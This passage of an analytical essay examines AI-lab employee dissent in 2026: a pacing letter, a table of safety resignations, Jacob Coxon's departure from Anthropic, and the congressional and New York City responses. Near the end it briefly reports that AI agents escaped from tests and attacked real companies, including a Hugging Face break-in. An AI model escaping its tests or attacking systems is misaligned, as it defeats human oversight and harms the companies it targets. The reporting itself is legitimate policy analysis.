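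By the evening of 28 July, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count by Andrew Trask that Mowshowitz quotes. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn, so they are rough. The percentages also can't show how many employees disagreed with the letter, because some may never have seen it and others avoid petitions.

The signatories did not all agree, either. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said survival required a coordinated slowdown. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

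The broad wording made this coalition possible but also drew the most criticism. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but "still softpedaling". He objected to the opening, which says AI could create a dramatically better future but this is not guaranteed. He argued that engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing would not begin by praising the commute. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft, but thought the organisers had struck nearly the best possible balance between saying more and getting more people to sign.

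### When the employer endorses the letter

Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." OpenAI said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to help develop the tools.

The companies could endorse the letter without changing their own conduct. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by going faster whatever its rivals do, although all of them might prefer that everyone went slower. An executive can sincerely want a general slowdown and still refuse to slow down first.

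Dissent normally means asking an organisation to do something it doesn't want to do. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. The letter urged their companies to resist U.S. military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were then reportedly negotiating the kind of contract Anthropic had refused, so the signatories were opposing a decision their employers seemed about to make. Google's military work grew anyway, and Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch resigned over it in the autumn.

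By that standard, *Pacing the Frontier* was not dissent at Anthropic or OpenAI. It was closer to dissent at Google and Meta, which don't appear to have endorsed it, though senior people at both signed. Almost a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some may have thought signing was risky. They might also have feared online abuse or a future employer's reaction.

Staff can still use a letter that their company has endorsed. The next time Anthropic opposes a law to slow the whole industry, an employee can quote the company's endorsement in a meeting. This works less well at OpenAI because "at some point in the future" sets no date or threshold, so nobody can show that the point has arrived.

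People who sign are also free to do more. Jacob Coxon and the Google researcher Joshua Engels are on the same list of signatories as Amodei, and both resigned six weeks later.

### Seven departures

The table compares people who left frontier developers between 2023 and 2026. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the posts by Steven Adler and Jan Leike. *One exit after another* (Tech Brew) covers Mrinank Sharma and Zoë Hitzig, who resigned in the same week. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) covers David Robinson. "None known" means no public record has been found.

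| Person and role | Stated reason | New fact that others could check | Cost | Company's reply | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Google vice president, May 2023 | To discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google" | None; he said Google had acted very responsibly | A senior post, at age 75 | Google said it remained committed to a responsible approach | Lasting attention; no decision clearly traced to it |
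| Jan Leike, co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | His team had struggled to get computing power | Not stated; he joined Anthropic that month | Altman agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" | Senators asked about computing power for safety |
| Steven Adler, OpenAI safety lead, January 2025 | The race to AGI is "a very risky gamble" | None | Not stated | None known | None known |
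| Mrinank Sharma, leader of Anthropic's safeguards research, February 2026 | "The world is in peril"; pressure to set aside what matters most | None | Not stated; he planned to study poetry | None known | None known |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI research scientist, February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT would tempt OpenAI to override its own rules | None; the advertising plan was public | Not stated | OpenAI had said it would label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers | None known |
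| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic pretraining researcher, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI are "gambling with our lives" | Executives are more afraid in private than in public; colleagues partly confirmed this | Anthropic shares due in two months | Anthropic cited its safeguards and openness about risk | Testimony to New York's city council; new urgency in Congress |
| David Robinson, leader of transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, October 2026 | OpenAI is not achieving "the level of care that I believe is needed" | None known; he pointed to test failures already public | Not stated | OpenAI said it was tightening security and working more with outside testers | None known |

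Only Leike revealed a new fact about how his employer treated safety work. Hitzig and Robinson criticised things readers could already examine, which makes their arguments easier to test than Sharma's or Adler's. Robinson also argued in his essay for *The Atlantic* that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which plan slowly and build in layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

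The seven had different complaints, so counting them as seven warnings of the same catastrophe would exaggerate how far they support one another. Hinton had no quarrel with Google, and Hitzig worried about what a company would do with people's confessions to a chatbot rather than about extinction.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked in commodity trading and joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and images. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he reportedly thought was more open about safety. He then grew more worried, partly because of the Hugging Face attack. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he told his bosses his concerns and considered moving to a safety role. He decided against it, saying, "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race."

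He resigned on Tuesday 8 September, after four months. He wrote on X that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less responsible. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions".

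Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and he didn't accuse it of breaking a rule. He feared that it would compromise safety, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Admitting that he hadn't seen this happen makes him more believable, since someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to volunteer it. But it also means that "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a judgement about taking part in the race at all, not a report of misconduct he had seen.

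Anthropic employees have to stay six months before any of their shares vest, and Coxon left two months short of that. If he earned the median for an Anthropic engineer, about $557,000 a year with roughly half of it in shares, he gave up about $140,000 in shares at the original price. He also lost the shares he would have earned later, as anyone who resigns does. By comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI. Still, someone who cared mainly about money would have waited until November to resign.

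Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and talk of superhuman AI could in theory make them more valuable. But he accused the company of gambling with people's lives just as it was considering a share listing, which would be an odd way to promote its shares.

Other insiders soon followed him. By Thursday Joe Benton, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and Engels at Google had announced their resignations. Engels told NBC News, "There are no adults in the room," according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Engels had signed the July letter and may already have been close to leaving, so Coxon might have affected only the timing.

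The following Sunday, Coxon said on NBC's *Meet the Press* that the companies should regulate themselves while Congress worked out longer-term rules. He called their leaders "completely genuine" about wanting to slow down. This fits his view that sincere people are stuck in a race, though it sounds milder than his post. Three weeks later he told New York's city council that the country needed "some kind of slowdown" and that switches for shutting down AI systems would help only in the short term.

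### Vague, self-selected or self-promoting

Tech Brew complained in February about employees who "gesture vaguely at existential concerns on X before disappearing into the sunset". Sharma's letter fits that description best. According to *‘World in peril’*, a news report on the letter, he described constant pressure to set aside what matters most but cited no specific incident or decision. Fortune (2026) also complained that Coxon's post left the public anxious and unsure what to do.

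Confidentiality agreements explain only some of this vagueness. Someone leaving Norhaven could lawfully name a public promise he thinks the company will break, or say which records a legislator should demand. He could also say what he had asked the company to change, if he can do so without revealing its secrets. Statements like these would give officials more to follow up than a general expression of dread.

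People who resign over safety are also an unusual sample, because those who are content stay and say nothing. By Trask's count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had about 26,000 staff between them. Suppose only 1% of them feared extinction, and 5% of those resigned publicly each year. That would produce

26,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 13

public resignations a year. Even a steady stream of departures is therefore compatible with the fear being rare.

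Other evidence suggests that the fear is not rare. Hubinger and Marks share it and stayed in their jobs. Nolan's 2026 article cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked about losing control of advanced AI. The survey was not limited to people who had resigned, but worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, and the results are now old. They support the claim that many experts see a serious risk, but not Hubinger's figure for the next ten years.

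The charge of self-promotion is harder to dismiss for some people than for others. A resignation can bring fame, speaking invitations or a job at a campaign group. Leike joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think OpenAI is careless, whereas Sharma said he wanted to become "invisible" and Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

A speaker's motive doesn't make a claim false. OpenAI's records would show whether Leike's team was short of computing power, even if he spoke out to help himself get his next job. Self-promotion is a greater concern when a warning rests only on the speaker's word.

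### Whether leaving removes the cautious

Suppose Norhaven has 100 people working on safety, of whom 40 would object to a reckless release. Ten of the 40 resign, and Norhaven replaces them from a pool in which only 20% would object. Two of the ten replacements would probably object, so the number of objectors falls from 40 to 32, and the next protest inside the company will be weaker.

Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. According to Nolan's 2025 article, Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left the company. He had also left, so he wasn't a neutral observer.

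But people who leave don't always stop working on safety. Leike went on doing alignment research at Anthropic after he left OpenAI. And objectors who stay do little good if executives never act on their advice. When Coxon, who was not a safety researcher, left Anthropic, the company lost someone cautious, but it also lost someone who was helping to make its models more powerful.

The loss is greatest when the person leaving has real power over a release or runs a test that nobody else understands. Someone in that position should usually stay while the company acts on what he finds. If it stops doing so, staying may only add his credibility to decisions he can't influence.

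### Attention

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. The count passed 115 million by the time Axios interviewed Coxon and 150 million soon afterwards. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of people who saw the post was smaller. Huamani (2026) therefore overstated the audience in *‘Gambling with our lives’* by writing that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

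Lichtenberg doubts that the argument had changed much since 2023. He thinks the public was more ready to listen because opposition to data centres had spread during 2026. In polls he cites, at least 71% of Americans opposed having one built near them. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

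The break-ins that summer probably mattered too. In 2024 Leike could only warn that building machines smarter than people would be dangerous, but by September 2026 readers knew that AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked real companies. Hubinger's reply also made it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy engineer.

### Decisions

Members of Congress reacted within about two days. Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special House session on AI. One House Democrat told Solender (2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*), "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

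Coxon's resignation gave existing proposals new urgency, but none of them is known to have become law by the start of December. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits his post with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the debate onto the same bill. But International Business Times reported that Cruz and Senator Bernie Sanders had been working separately on their own bills. Representative Ted Lieu called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing a bill on AI kill switches, so he clearly thought the case for it was already strong.

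The official event most clearly traceable to him was a hearing in New York on 5 October, at which Julie Menin, the speaker of the city council, asked him to testify. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, testified remotely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Meta sent someone too. xAI didn't appear, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

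Menin was already promoting a package of bills before the hearing. Gioino (2026) reported on 25 September, in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that she insisted the city did not want to stifle innovation. One bill would give whistleblowers who report violations a share of the fines that AI companies pay as a result, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Another would let people sue developers over some harms and require outside checks on some systems before companies deploy them in the city. The council doesn't appear to have voted on the package yet. If it approves the reward, insiders will have a financial reason to report violations, which neither California's SB 53 nor the federal whistleblower bill gives them.

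Amodei published his essay about slowing down four days after Coxon resigned. In it, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. Given the timing, Coxon may have hastened the announcement, but the summer's incidents explain the policy at least as well. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said just before the resignation that he favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules, and Amodei dated his own change of mind to the previous few months.

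The July letter raises the same difficulty. Nolan wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training partly in response to concerns like those in the letter. But Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause, and the break-in would have been reason enough without the letter.

The effect of Leike's departure is easier to trace. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to give his team, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. After he wrote that the team had struggled for computing power, five senators asked Altman in July 2024 whether OpenAI would honour its commitment. Altman answered publicly that the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This promise was looser than the original because OpenAI, which had already dissolved Leike's team, could decide which of its existing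 projects counted as safety.

The most concrete changes followed narrower complaints. OpenAI dropped its exit terms after Kokotajlo and others refused to sign them and the press published the documents. Google changed its contracts for new British staff after Liguori and Kirsch exposed the lifetime ban on criticism. In both cases anyone could read the clause, and the company could remove it in a week or two without losing customers. Coxon wants several rival companies and at least two governments to slow down together, which nobody could have arranged by December.
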